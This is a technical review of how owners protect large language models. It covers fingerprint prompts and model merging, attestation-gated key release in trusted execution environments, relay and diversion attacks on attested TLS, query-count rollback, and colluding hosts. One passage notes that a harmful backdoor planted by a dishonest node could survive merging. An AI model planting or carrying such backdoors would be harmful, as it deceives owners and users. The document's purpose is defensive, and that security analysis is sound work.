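Most schemes keep the whole fingerprint in the weights, where a thief can study and alter it. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues move part of the secret to a separate encoder that the thief never receives. The encoder scrambles a piece of text, and the owner trains the model to recover the original. The researchers report that verification succeeded on all 12 models they tested, despite more than ten types of attack. However, they ran these attacks on their own defence, and several earlier schemes also did well in their designers' tests.

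### The argument for several machines

In Cheng and colleagues' scheme, one platform adds every fingerprint and later decides whether a host has broken its licence. An earlier version of the paper calls this platform the Sentient Protocol, and six of the twelve authors list the Sentient Foundation as an affiliation. An owner who uses the scheme therefore has to trust an organisation with its own commercial interests.

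A dishonest platform could pass the secret prompts to a host or keep an unmarked copy of the model. It could also claim a model it had never marked by presenting one of the model's normal answers as a secret response. Cheng and colleagues would prevent such false claims with Chain & Hash, a scheme that derives the responses from a secret key by a fixed calculation, so that the platform cannot invent a matching prompt and response afterwards.

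To reduce the remaining need for trust, they suggest replacing the platform with several machines, called nodes, run by different parties. Some of those parties may be dishonest, so each node would work inside a TEE. But their method adds all the fingerprints in a single training run, which they considered too demanding for TEEs with "limited resources". They therefore propose training a separate copy of the model on each node, using a share of the fingerprints, and then merging the copies.

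### How merging combines the copies

Merging works because every copy starts from the same model, so each weight in one copy corresponds to the same weight in the others. Weight averaging, in this setting, means taking the average of the copies' values for each weight. TIES, a method from 2023, is more selective:

1. For each copy, it works out how much every weight has changed from the original model and discards the smallest changes.
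2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining increases and decreases and keeps whichever direction has the larger total.
3. It averages only the changes in that direction and adds the result to the original weight.

Suppose four nodes change two weights as follows, and TIES keeps only the larger change from each node.

| | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Node A | +8 | +1 |
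| Node B | +1 | +6 |
| Node C | −1 | +4 |
| Node D | 0 | −3 |
| Result of weight averaging | +2 | +2 |
| Result of TIES | +8 | +5 |

Node A's fingerprints depend on its large change to the first weight. The other nodes hardly alter that weight, so averaging shrinks the change to a quarter of its size, whereas TIES keeps it at full size. For the second weight, TIES discards node A's small change. The increases of 6 and 4 outweigh node D's decrease of 3, so TIES averages the two increases and drops the decrease. If node D's fingerprints depended on that decrease, the merged model may lose them.

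### The four-node test

Cheng and colleagues tested the idea by merging four copies of a model, each with its own 256 fingerprints, and checking the merged model for all 1,024. With natural prompts, the merged model recalled 100% of them, whether the copies were merged with TIES or weight averaging. With random-token prompts, it recalled 93% after TIES and 72% after weight averaging.

The perfect score is surprising, since averaging four copies should weaken each node's changes considerably. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues merged a Llama 3.1 8B carrying 1,024 fingerprints with unmarked versions of the same model. Between 61% and 74% of the fingerprints survived when the marked model made up half of the merge, but only 4% to 12% survived when it made up a fifth. Based on those results, a copy that makes up a quarter of a merge should lose most of its fingerprints.

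One possible explanation is that the four nodes' changes overlap. Each node trains the model to answer a short piece of ordinary text with an odd word, so the nodes may push some weights in the same direction, and averaging preserves the changes they share. Unrelated strings of tokens may produce less overlap. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, and they tried the method only with four nodes. They also did not report how useful the merged models were, or how many fingerprints survived fine-tuning after the merge. An owner would need to measure both before relying on the method.

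Studies that treat merging as an attack disagree about which fingerprint prompts survive it. *DNF* (2026) reports the opposite of the four-node result. When a marked model made up 50% to 60% of a merge, Chain & Hash fingerprints that used natural prompts largely disappeared, while those that used rare tokens survived much better. But *KinGuard* (2026) found that merging quickly erased both kinds, and *CTCC* (2025) found that Chain & Hash failed even when the marked model made up 80% of the merge.

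These results complicate the distributed plan, because Cheng and colleagues suggest using Chain & Hash to prevent false claims. But an owner can keep the main idea of Chain & Hash without its weak fingerprints. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues explain how to use a secret key to choose among Perinucleus responses, which gives similar protection against false claims.

Newer fingerprints survive merging better in their designers' own tests. KinGuard teaches the model a body of connected knowledge instead of isolated pairs, and nearly all of its fingerprints survived at every merging ratio. *ForgetMark* (2026) marks a model by making it forget selected information. The mark resists merging but fades as a customer keeps fine-tuning the model, because the model gradually returns to its original answers.

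### Merging by customers

Customers also merge models for ordinary reasons. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes users who combine a mathematics model with a German one, or who merge a fine-tuned copy back into the original to restore lost skills. Some merge several times. If every parent descends from the marked model, they may all carry the fingerprints. Merging with an unmarked model dilutes them, and after two equal merges in a row with unmarked models, the marked model contributes only a quarter of the result.

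An owner who can inspect a suspect model's internals has another way to identify its parents. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares attention patterns, which show how strongly a model relates each token to the others. In a test on a merge of three models, the merged model had similarity scores of 0.96 to 1.00 with each parent. The owner doesn't need to add anything to the model beforehand, but the method doesn't work on a service that returns only text.

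### Whether limited resources still require several machines

Dividing the fingerprints among nodes shortens each node's training but barely reduces the memory it needs, because every node still has to fine-tune the whole model. The number of fingerprints hardly affects peak memory, since Cheng and colleagues process them in batches of 16 per GPU. Compared with a node that has 1,024 fingerprints, a node with 256 would finish in perhaps a quarter of the time but need nearly as much memory.

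Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB before activations, and keeping the original weights for averaging adds 14 GB. The total of 126 GB still fits on one B200 GPU. The four L4 GPUs in the original experiment had only 96 GB combined, so the researchers must have saved memory, perhaps by storing some numbers in fewer bits.

The job would also be practical in confidential mode. A throughput loss of 10% to 30% would lengthen an hour of training to about 67 to 86 minutes.

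The argument makes more sense if the limit was speed rather than memory. Cheng and colleagues note that a TEE based on Intel TDX can use all of a machine's memory. But they did not consider confidential GPUs commercially available, so they had to plan for training on ordinary processors. Training takes much more computing than running a model, so dividing the fingerprints among four slow machines would at least have shortened the training time.

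Memory is still a constraint for very large models, and dividing the fingerprints among nodes makes it worse. To fully fine-tune a trillion-parameter model, each of four nodes would need its own eleven machines with eight B200s each, or 44 machines in total.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) is a better way to save memory. It freezes the original weights and represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices 16 numbers wide have 131,072 in total, or 0.8% as many. Using LoRA throughout a 7-billion-parameter model reduces the memory needed, excluding activations, from 112 GB to about 15 GB, nearly all of it for the frozen weights.

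The saving is smaller in practice, because activations still take up memory. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) cites a threefold reduction in GPU memory for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues point to another method, which estimates weight updates using only forward passes. It stores no gradients, so it needs little more memory than inference.

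LoRA may also suit fingerprints that must survive a merge with another model. *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025) trains them as a separate low-rank addition, which the owner can transfer to related models. When the researchers merged a fingerprinted mathematics model with a Llama 2 chat model, more of these fingerprints survived than of those trained directly into the weights.

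### What several nodes do for trust

One TEE can already remove much of the need to trust the platform. The owner can use remote attestation to check that the TEE is running the agreed program. That program can generate the fingerprints inside the TEE, train the model, and encrypt the list of secrets so that only the owner can read it. If the hardware and the program are sound, the platform's staff see neither the secrets nor the unmarked weights.

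If a single TEE adds all 1,024 fingerprints and then fails, the attacker learns every one. With four nodes adding 256 each, a failure at one exposes only its 256, and the owner can still use the other 768. Using processors from different manufacturers makes the same flaw less likely to affect all the nodes.

But every node has to hold the unmarked model, and an attacker needs to break into only one of them to copy it. If each TEE had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the four would fail would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Losing the unmarked model is worse for the owner than losing the list of fingerprints, because a stolen copy would contain nothing to identify it. The owner can reduce this risk by adding some fingerprints privately before sending the model to the nodes. Cheng and colleagues want their scheme to support repeated marking, so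 that each descendant of a model carries its ancestors' fingerprints as well as its own.

Merging also doesn't protect against a dishonest node. A fingerprint is technically a backdoor, a hidden response that the model is trained to give to a certain input. If one node's fingerprints survive the merge, a harmful backdoor from that node could too. TIES might keep it at full strength if no other node changed the same weights. The owner therefore has to attest every node's training program before accepting its copy.

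### Who performs the merge

Cheng and colleagues do not specify who should merge the copies. That party would have considerable power, because it receives a complete model from each node and, for TIES, also needs the unmarked original.

Even without the original, a dishonest merger could remove many of the marks by taking the median of every weight. In the numerical example, the average change to the first weight is +2, but the median is only +0.5 because three of the four nodes barely changed that weight. The median would therefore cancel much of what any single node added, but not the changes that several nodes shared. The merger could also keep the four copies and compare their answers to each new prompt, which would expose a secret prompt because only one copy had learned the odd response.

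| Machine that an attacker controls | Access to the unmarked model | Fingerprints at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A single TEE that adds all 1,024 | Yes | All 1,024 |
| One of four nodes | Yes | 256 |
| The merger, using weight averaging | No, but it can approximate it | All 1,024, by comparing copies |
| The merger, using TIES | Yes | All 1,024, by using the original instead |

The merge therefore needs its own TEE, and the nodes should encrypt their copies so that only the attested merging program can read them. This program is much easier to protect than the training because it is short enough to review thoroughly and weight averaging needs no GPU. It can also process the copies a few megabytes at a time, so even an early SGX enclave could run it.

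Someone also has to check that the merged model still has its fingerprints. Each node can test its own 256 prompts on the merged model and report how many produce the expected response. If the merger did this, it would need the complete list of fingerprints, which would undo the benefit of dividing the secrets. The owner can measure the model's usefulness separately, because that requires no secrets.

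Giving each customer a differently marked copy adds work. For 50 customers, a single TEE would have to train 50 models, while four nodes would have to train 200 in total and merge the results 50 times. An owner who controls the whole process and has access to a confidential GPU has little reason to split the work across nodes. Splitting it is more useful when several organisations own a model jointly and none of them will let another hold the complete list of fingerprints.

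## Releasing the weights only to a verified machine

The owner encrypts the model and withholds the decryption key until remote attestation shows that the customer's machine is running approved software in a genuine TEE. Skipping almost any step of this procedure gives the host a way to read the weights.

Suppose a company licenses a 70-billion-parameter model to a hospital. The hospital is the host because it will run the model on its own server, which has a confidential GPU.

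### Preparing the software and the weights

The company first builds the program that will run the model. The build should be reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Otherwise nobody can confirm that the program matches the reviewed code. An intruder on the company's build machine could add a few lines that copy out the weights, and the company would then approve the altered program. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating the build machine as another system that needs attestation.

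Next, the company records the measurement it will accept. Without a measurement to check against, attestation would show only that the hospital has a genuine TEE, so the hospital could run its own program there and save the weights to disk.

Checking the launch measurement may not be enough. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from the vendor Confidential AI, explains that Kubernetes starts containers (packaged programs) after the virtual machine has launched. Two different containers on one virtual machine therefore have the same attestation, and an owner who checks only the launch measurement would give the key to either. Confidential AI also checks the container's hash and its start-up options. It checks the options because an approved program might have a debugging option that writes its memory to a log.

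The company then encrypts the weights, using a different key for each customer so that one leaked key exposes only one copy. Without encryption, the hospital could copy the weights from its own disk. The program also has to check that it has opened the right disk. GitLab's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* (2025) describes a flaw in Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems that runs containers in confidential virtual machines. A host could supply a specially made volume that opened with any password and let the host read whatever the program wrote to it.

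The hospital now launches the TEE. If it started the program on an unprotected virtual machine instead, the processor would not sign a valid report, so the company would withhold the key.

Even a correct launch uses some data from the host, such as tables describing the machine's devices. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) reports that the operating system inside Contrast's virtual machines would run code the host had hidden in those tables. The company therefore needs software that restricts what it accepts from the host.

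### Checking the evidence and sending the key

The company sends the TEE a random number, called a challenge, which the TEE must include in its signed report. Without a fresh challenge, the hospital could submit an old report from a TEE whose private key it has since stolen. One version of Keylime, an open-source attestation system, sent the same challenge every time, so an attacker could stockpile good reports. According to Corgea, other checks limited each stockpiled report to a single use.

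The company also has to check that the report contains the challenge it sent. Cocos AI, a confidential-computing platform, could accept reports from AMD processors with the challenge field empty. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) list this flaw at 9.1 on the standard ten-point severity scale in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*.

The company then compares the report with its policy, which should cover at least three things:

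- **Measurement.** The hash must match the approved program.
- **Debug mode.** This must be off, because it lets the host read the TEE's memory. The launch measurement can be the same with debug mode on or off, so checking the hash alone would miss it.
- **Firmware version.** This must be recent, because the hospital could otherwise keep firmware with known flaws.

Policies can contain mistakes too. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies Contrast generated did not detect every substituted container image, a flaw it rated critical.

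An owner can check the report itself or use a verification service. Since June 2026, customers of Google's Confidential Space can have Intel's service verify the environment before they release any keys, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). They no longer have to rely on Google to check its own machines, but they still have to trust the maker of the processor.

If the report passes, the company encrypts the key to the weights with the public key in the report, so that only the attested TEE can decrypt it. If the company sent the key as plaintext, the hospital could intercept it. Confidential AI automates this step with a key broker, a program that holds the keys and policies. The broker runs in its own confidential virtual machine because administrators could read its keys or change its policies if it ran on an ordinary server in the hospital.

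Finally, the program decrypts the weights directly into protected memory. If it wrote them to a temporary file or included them in a crash report, the hospital could read them.

### Matching the processor to the GPU

The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report, and both reports have to come from the same machine. If the company collects them separately, the hospital could send a genuine report from its processor together with one from a confidential GPU in another building, and attach an ordinary GPU to the virtual machine. Using the same challenge for both reports doesn't prevent this, because the hospital can forward the challenge to the distant GPU.

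The company can solve this problem by having the approved program check the GPU. The driver inside the TEE opens an encrypted session with the GPU and requests its report through that session. The program then checks the manufacturer's signature, the firmware version and whether confidential mode is on, and refuses to load the weights if any check fails. It can also include a hash of the GPU's report in the processor's report, which gives the company one signed record covering both. On a server with eight GPUs, the program has to check all eight.

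CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, an evaluation of early-access Google Cloud machines, used separate verification services from Intel and NVIDIA. A pass from both shows that the two chips are genuine but not that they are in the same server, so owners who use the manufacturers' services still need to establish that link.

### Where the encrypted connection ends

Keys and prompts usually travel over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. An ordinary TLS certificate identifies the server but not the software it runs. Attested TLS adds an attestation report that identifies the software. The encrypted connection must end inside the attested TEE, because otherwise the host can read everything sent over it.

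*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced Intel's RA-TLS design, warned that a compromised machine could present another machine's report as its own. In 2026 Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and co-authors showed that later designs had not solved the problem. Their research comes from two papers about different attacks, although SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes it as a single study.

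*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes diversion attacks on RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard, both of which replace the server's usual certificate with the attestation report. The client learns what software the server runs, but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any TEE running the same software, and can read the traffic if it has broken into that TEE. A single compromised TEE anywhere in the world could allow attacks on every such connection.

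The seven failed methods in the press reports come from *Intra-handshake.fail*, a paper by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet accepted at the ESORICS 2026 conference. It concerns designs that send the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. These designs try to tie the report to the connection by including a particular value in it. The researchers tested four values:

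- the random number that the client sends to open the connection
- a separate random challenge for attestation
- the early exporter, a value that both sides calculate near the start of the handshake
- the server's public key

They also tested three combinations of these values. ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, found a relay attack against all seven methods. Against the combination of a challenge and a public key, the attack works as follows:

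1. The client connects to the attacker by mistake and sends a fresh challenge.
2. The attacker opens its own connection to the real TEE and forwards the challenge.
3. The TEE returns a genuine report containing the challenge and its public key.
4. The attacker passes the report to the client and completes the handshake with the TEE's private key, which it has stolen earlier.
5. The client accepts the report and encrypts its data with keys that it shares with the attacker.

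The attack requires a stolen private key, which is hard to get. Sardar and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need to break into the TEE to get it, because faulty random-number generation can make the key predictable. They cite a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They have not published a working exploit or taken data from any real system.

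NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the official US record of the relay flaw, covers Cocos AI on Intel and AMD processors. Sardar and colleagues rate the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and list several other affected systems.

| System | Status by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Relay flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, which the developer acknowledged |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's sample implementation | Withdrawn from active use in July |
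| Privasys | Moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |

The recommended fix is to attest after the handshake. By then the two sides share a secret that they have never sent over the network, and the TEE can include a value derived from it in the attestation report. A relay attacker has one connection to the client and another to the TEE, each with its own secret, so the value in the TEE's report will not match the one the client derives from its own connection.

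Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose another fix, TLSLatch, in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. TLSLatch requires no changes to existing applications. It attests that the server's contribution to the shared secret came from inside the TEE, and it holds back outgoing data until this check succeeds.

The vendor Anjuna argues that the researchers broke a particular way of building the protocol, and that the hardware and remote attestation itself remain sound. This argument is fair when applied to the relay attack. The attack also matters less to a model owner than to someone sending private prompts, because a host that can extract a private key from a TEE could probably extract the weights too.

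Diversion is more serious for the owner. Attesting after the handshake doesn't prevent it, because a compromised TEE can produce a valid report for its own connection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation owns the machine, so that a client can insist on an organisation whose buildings are secure. This helps only if the organisation is trustworthy. A company with a few known customers could also record the identifying numbers of their processors and release keys only to those processors. That would stop an outsider with a compromised TEE, but not a customer, such as a hospital, that had broken into its own registered server.

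### Permission for every query

Key release gives the hospital access to the model as a whole. Cheng and colleagues describe a stricter design in which each query also needs a token signed by the owner:

1. The hospital computes h(x), a short code derived from its question x, and sends the code to the company.
2. If the company approves, it signs the code with its secret key k and returns the token p = σ(h(x), k), where σ is the signing method.
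3. The hospital gives x and p to the program in the TEE.
4. The program computes h(x) again and checks the signature with the company's public key. It runs the model if the token is valid, and otherwise refuses or returns noise.

The hospital cannot reuse one question's token for another question, because the code would be different. It also doesn't have to show the company its questions. The company could guess a short or predictable question from a simple hash, but adding a secret random number to the calculation prevents this.

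In ordinary software, the hospital could delete the token check and run the model freely, because it already has the weights. It can also delete the check from a program meant for a TEE, but doing so changes the program's measurement. The altered program then fails attestation and cannot obtain the key, so the weights stay encrypted.

In Cheng and colleagues' outline, the program decrypts the weights only after verifying a token. Doing this for every query would be impractical for the hospital's model, which takes about 14 seconds to copy to a confidential GPU. A practical version would keep the weights in protected memory between queries and check only the tokens.

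Tokens let the company count queries securely, which it needs to do because a customer with enough answers can train a copy of the model. Cheng and colleagues also want owners to use tokens to enforce ethical rules. But an owner who sees only h(x) cannot tell what a question is about, so the program in the TEE would have to apply those rules. The main practical drawback is that every query requires contact with the company, so the model stops working whenever the company's server is unavailable.

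### DeepAttest and device-specific models

An earlier system, *DeepAttest* (2019), used a TEE to control which models a device could run. Chen, Fu and colleagues designed it to protect companies that sell AI hardware and want customers to run only models bought from them. Its "fingerprint" is a pattern in the weights, unlike the secret prompts and responses used to prove ownership.

The device maker gives each device a secret code and converts it into a list of numbers f. It then fine-tunes the model to reduce

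L = L₀ + γ × mean squared error (f − Xw)

where L₀ is the model's usual training loss, w is a set of averaged weights from one layer, X is a secret matrix, and γ sets how strongly the training favours the fingerprint. Suppose f is (1, −1). Training adjusts the weights until Xw is close to that, perhaps (0.97, −1.02). The device's TEE later computes Xw from the loaded model and recovers the code. If any bit is wrong, the device stops running the model.

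The TEE checks the model when it starts, when the operating system reports a change in the relevant memory, and at timed intervals. It reads only the marked layer, which made up 10% to 13% of each model tested. *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, a later summary by Chen, Fu and colleagues, reports that these checks added 0.7% to the running time of the VGG16 image model and 1.9% to that of the smaller MobileNet. Running a whole model inside SGX took about 12 times as long as running it unprotected. The GPU version existed only in simulation.

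DeepAttest does not keep a model secret, because the weights remain in ordinary memory, where a customer could copy them and then run them on a device without the check. A model owner could combine DeepAttest with key release to make an approved device reject altered weights, but authenticated encryption achieves this without fine-tuning.

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google offers a commercial version of the hospital arrangement. It does not publish Gemini's weights, and some customers cannot send their data to an outside cloud. In April 2025, Shirodkar (2025), the head of Google Distributed Cloud, announced that these customers would be able to run Gemini on NVIDIA Blackwell systems in their own buildings. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that by August an air-gapped version, which needs no connection to Google,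 was generally available and a connected version was in preview.

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, the connected version runs on dedicated hardware that Google manages and attaches to the customer's local network. The customer first obtains and installs Google-certified hardware and prepares the site to meet Google's requirements. When ordering the service, the customer gives Google Cloud the information it needs to manage the software and attest the confidential virtual machines that hold the models.

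Google has more control in this arrangement than the company in the hospital example. It chooses which machines are acceptable and manages their software, so the customer has less opportunity to attack the TEE as an administrator. The customer still has physical access to the machines. A smaller model owner could copy much of this arrangement by supplying the server along with the model and keeping the administrator account.

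The air-gapped version offers less of that control. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains that customers host, control and manage the infrastructure themselves. The system can run without contacting Google, so Google cannot count on a live connection to recheck a machine or cut off a customer who breaks the licence. Google therefore has to rely more on contracts and the customer's own security.

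### Expiry, revocation and offline use

The company cannot take back a key that a TEE already holds. It can refuse to send the key again, but that has no effect until the server restarts, which may not happen for months. Microsoft therefore treats each release as a lease, which the machine can renew only if a new attestation report meets the owner's policy.

With a 24-hour lease, the program must pass attestation every day, and it deletes the key and the weights from memory if it fails. The hospital cannot remove this rule without changing the program's measurement. If the company cancels the licence just after a renewal, the hospital can use the model for almost another day. A one-hour lease would reduce that to an hour, but a network failure longer than an hour could then shut down the hospital's service.

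Renewals also let the company respond to newly discovered flaws by requiring newer firmware. Requiring the update immediately would cut off customers who have not yet installed it, while waiting would leave the weights on machines with a known flaw. Revocation does not help once a host has extracted the weights, because the host no longer needs the key.

The lease also depends on a reliable clock. The host can often influence a virtual machine's clock, so a program that only compares today's date with the licence's end date might run indefinitely if the host keeps setting the clock back. The program needs a signed time from the company or a hardware timer that the host cannot change.

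Microsoft notes that disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation or policy updates and must enforce their rules locally. They can still renew a lease without a network. The TEE produces a report and a random challenge, which someone carries to the company on a storage device. The company checks the report and sends back a signed renewal containing the challenge, so the hospital cannot reuse an old one. This might be practical every three months but not every day, so an offline customer could keep using a cancelled model for much longer.

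### Restoring an old state to get more queries

A limit on the number of queries is harder to enforce than an end date. Suppose the licence allows 1,000 queries and the program keeps the count in a sealed file on the hospital's disk. The hospital copies the disk on the first day, when the count is 0. Sealing doesn't guarantee that the file is the latest version, so after 1,000 queries the hospital can restore the copy, restart the program and get another 1,000. The hospital could also start ten TEEs from the same disk and get 10,000 queries at once.

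The safest remedy is for the company to keep the count. Each time the program starts, it generates a new key pair and passes attestation. The company then immediately deducts perhaps 100 queries from the hospital's 1,000 and sends them to the program as an allowance, encrypted for the new key pair so that it works only once. The program keeps its remaining allowance in protected memory. Restarting the program loses any unused queries, and each additional TEE needs its own allowance.

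Issuing a token for each query also lets the company keep the count. If the hospital restored the disk, it could only repeat questions for which it already had tokens. To prevent this repetition as well, the company could make each token valid only for the TEE's current key pair, and the program could keep a list of used tokens in memory.

Both remedies rely on the key pair being new. Sardar and colleagues warn that restoring a random-number generator to an earlier state can make a program generate the same keys again. The program should therefore draw new random values from the processor each time it starts.

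An offline machine cannot get the current count from the company, but some security chips contain a counter that only goes up, and the program can check the sealed file against it. The program must also confirm that the chip is the original, because the hospital could replace it with a new one whose counter is at zero. Without such a counter, the company cannot reliably enforce a query limit offline, and a fixed fee for each machine would be more realistic.

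## Checking an ownership claim

An owner who suspects an online service of running a copy of their model usually cannot see the service's weights, so they can only send their secret fingerprint prompts and read the answers. How strongly a match supports the claim depends on how many fingerprints still work, who sent the prompts, and whether the accuser could have made up the prompt-answer pairs afterwards.

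### How many checks it takes

Cheng and colleagues propose a licensing scheme in which checkers send secret prompts to catch hosts that answer queries without permission. The checkers report each answer to the platform that manages the licences, and a host loses a deposit if it gave the secret response with no permission on record.

Each prompt works only once, so the number of fingerprints limits the number of checks. If the host obtains permission for a randomly chosen fraction a of its queries, the probability that n independent checks all fail to detect the cheating is aⁿ.

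With 1,024 fingerprints and a = 0.986, the probability that the host evades detection, aⁿ, is about one in 1.9 million, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' figure of less than one in a million. In their appendix, however, they mislabel 1 − aⁿ, the probability of detection, as the probability of evasion.

Fewer fingerprints make small-scale cheating much harder to catch. In the table, 712 is the number of fingerprints that survived ordinary fine-tuning in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, and 256 is the number each checker gets when four checkers split the full set equally.

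| Working fingerprints | Chance that a host at 98.6% escapes | Hosts that escape less than once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 in 1.9 million | Those below 98.6% |
| 712, after fine-tuning | 1 in 23,000 | Those below 98.0% |
| 256, held by one honest checker | 1 in 37 | Those below 94.7% |
| 178, the same checker after fine-tuning | 1 in 12 | Those below 92.5% |

Even 178 fingerprints are enough to catch a host that cheats on a larger scale. A host that runs a tenth of its queries without permission would escape detection about once in 140 million times. If it gets permission for 98.6% of its queries, the owner needs about 71 checks on average to catch it. That takes about 25 days if the owner spreads 1,024 prompts evenly over a one-year licence.

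The formula assumes that the host cannot tell a test from an ordinary query. A host that recognises likely tests, such as random-token prompts, can get permission for those and answer all other queries without it.

A thief with no licence has no permissions, so a is zero and one working fingerprint is enough to identify the model as a copy. The owner should still check several fingerprints, because a single match could be a coincidence.

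### Checkers who may be dishonest

Cheng and colleagues want many independent checkers, whom they call provers, to do this work for a small fee. A dishonest checker could warn the host about the prompts or tamper with the answers it reports. It could also frame an honest host by reporting a correct prompt and response without ever having contacted the host's service. Three rules limit the damage:

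- Each checker receives its own set of prompts, which no other checker has.
- The checkers receive only the prompts, while the platform keeps the responses.
- At least one checker has to be honest.

Because each checker has its own set of prompts, a checker who sells its set cannot spoil anyone else's. After such a sale, the owner can rely only on the honest checkers' prompts, which is why the table includes a row for 256. Withholding the responses makes framing difficult, because a checker who has not queried the model would have to guess the secret response.

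That last protection fails if the checker can get a copy with the same fingerprint. The checker could run the prompt on that copy and report the response as the host's. An owner could prevent this by having checkers run an attested program in a TEE. The program would contact the host's server itself and sign the answer it receives.

### Hosts that compare their copies

Customers can also work together against the owner by pooling their copies, sending each query to all of them and comparing the answers. When every copy has different fingerprints, only one gives the odd response to a secret prompt. The group can hide that response from the checker by refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree, or by returning the majority answer. With k copies, the refusal method takes at least k times as much computing as running one copy, and majority voting takes at least k/2 times as much.

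Cheng and colleagues' defence is to put the same fingerprint in many copies, so that the colluders' copies agree on some of the secret responses. Suppose an owner has 50 customers and expects no more than two of them to collude by refusing. The owner divides the customers into groups A, B and C and creates three fingerprints. The first goes into every copy outside group A, the second into every copy outside group B, and the third into every copy outside group C.

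Two colluders can belong to at most two groups. If they are in A and B, both of their copies have the fingerprint that skips C, so both give that fingerprint's secret response and the service returns it. The checker then knows that the colluders are not in C, and repeats the process with new groupings until only the colluders are left. The same design also catches three colluders who use majority voting.

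If the owner could add fingerprints as the search went along, finding a group of up to K colluders among N customers would take at most K(K + 1) log₂ N queries, or about 34 in this example. But the fingerprints have to be in the model before the customers receive it. The owner therefore has to prepare many random groupings in advance, and the number of fingerprints grows in proportion to

(K² log N + K⁴ log K) × log(1/δ)

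where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Cheng and colleagues suggest planning for perhaps ten colluders. The K⁴ log K term alone is then about 23,000, before multiplying by log(1/δ) and a constant that they do not give. That is close to the largest number that researchers have added to an 8-billion-parameter model without making it much less useful, so the defence is more realistic against two or three colluders than against ten.

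It also assumes that colluders follow one of the two simple methods. If colluders can answer in any way they like when their copies disagree, the only solution Cheng and colleagues offer is to give every possible group of colluders its own fingerprints. With 50 customers and groups of five, there are 2.1 million groups. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers would be prohibitive.

In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) suggest a simpler arrangement in which every pair of copies shares at least two fingerprints. This takes N(N − 1) fingerprints for N customers, so 50 customers would need 2,450, with 98 in each copy. Three colluders could still escape by answering only when all three copies agree, unless the owner also added fingerprints that all three share. Xiong and colleagues instead encrypt their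 fingerprints, so that colluders who find some of them should learn nothing useful about the rest.

Sharing fingerprints between copies makes it easier for a dishonest checker to frame a host, because the checker can learn the secret response from almost any other customer's copy. An owner who adopts this defence therefore has a greater need for checkers that run in TEEs.

### Accusers who make false claims

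A dishonest accuser could pass off a competitor's normal answers as fingerprints. The usual remedy is to require the owner to commit to the fingerprints in advance. The owner computes a cryptographic hash of the model, the fingerprints and its own name, and publishes the hash with a trusted timestamp. In a later dispute, the owner reveals the fingerprints, and anyone can check that they match the hash. An accuser who chose the fingerprints after seeing the competitor's model cannot produce an early enough commitment.

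*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is not enough for image classifiers. The attack uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a model to give the wrong label. The same changes often work on other models trained for the same task. The accuser prepares 100 such images and commits to them. When a competitor later releases a model trained on similar data, it tends to give the same wrong labels, which look like evidence of copying. The accuser needs no access to the competitor's model, which need not even exist at the time of the commitment.

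Liu and colleagues tried the attack on six ownership tests, and it succeeded against all of them at a realistic threshold for deciding that a model is a copy. They also used it to falsely claim ownership of the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition service. In five of the tests, Rekognition gave the planned wrong answer for 68% of the images, above the realistic thresholds, which ranged from 3% to 56%. The sixth test uses a different kind of score. Preparing the images took about ten minutes on one GPU, after the researchers had trained two helper models. The strictest thresholds stopped some false claims on other image datasets but none of those against Rekognition.

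These results do not transfer directly to secret prompts for language models, because nobody can adjust the words of a sentence as finely as the pixels of an image. But some owners identify their language models by natural features of the models' answers instead of training fingerprints into them. Xiong and colleagues point out that anyone who can query such a model can extract similar features and claim the model as their own. *FIT-Print* (2025) likewise found that false claims succeeded against three existing methods that test a model's natural behaviour.

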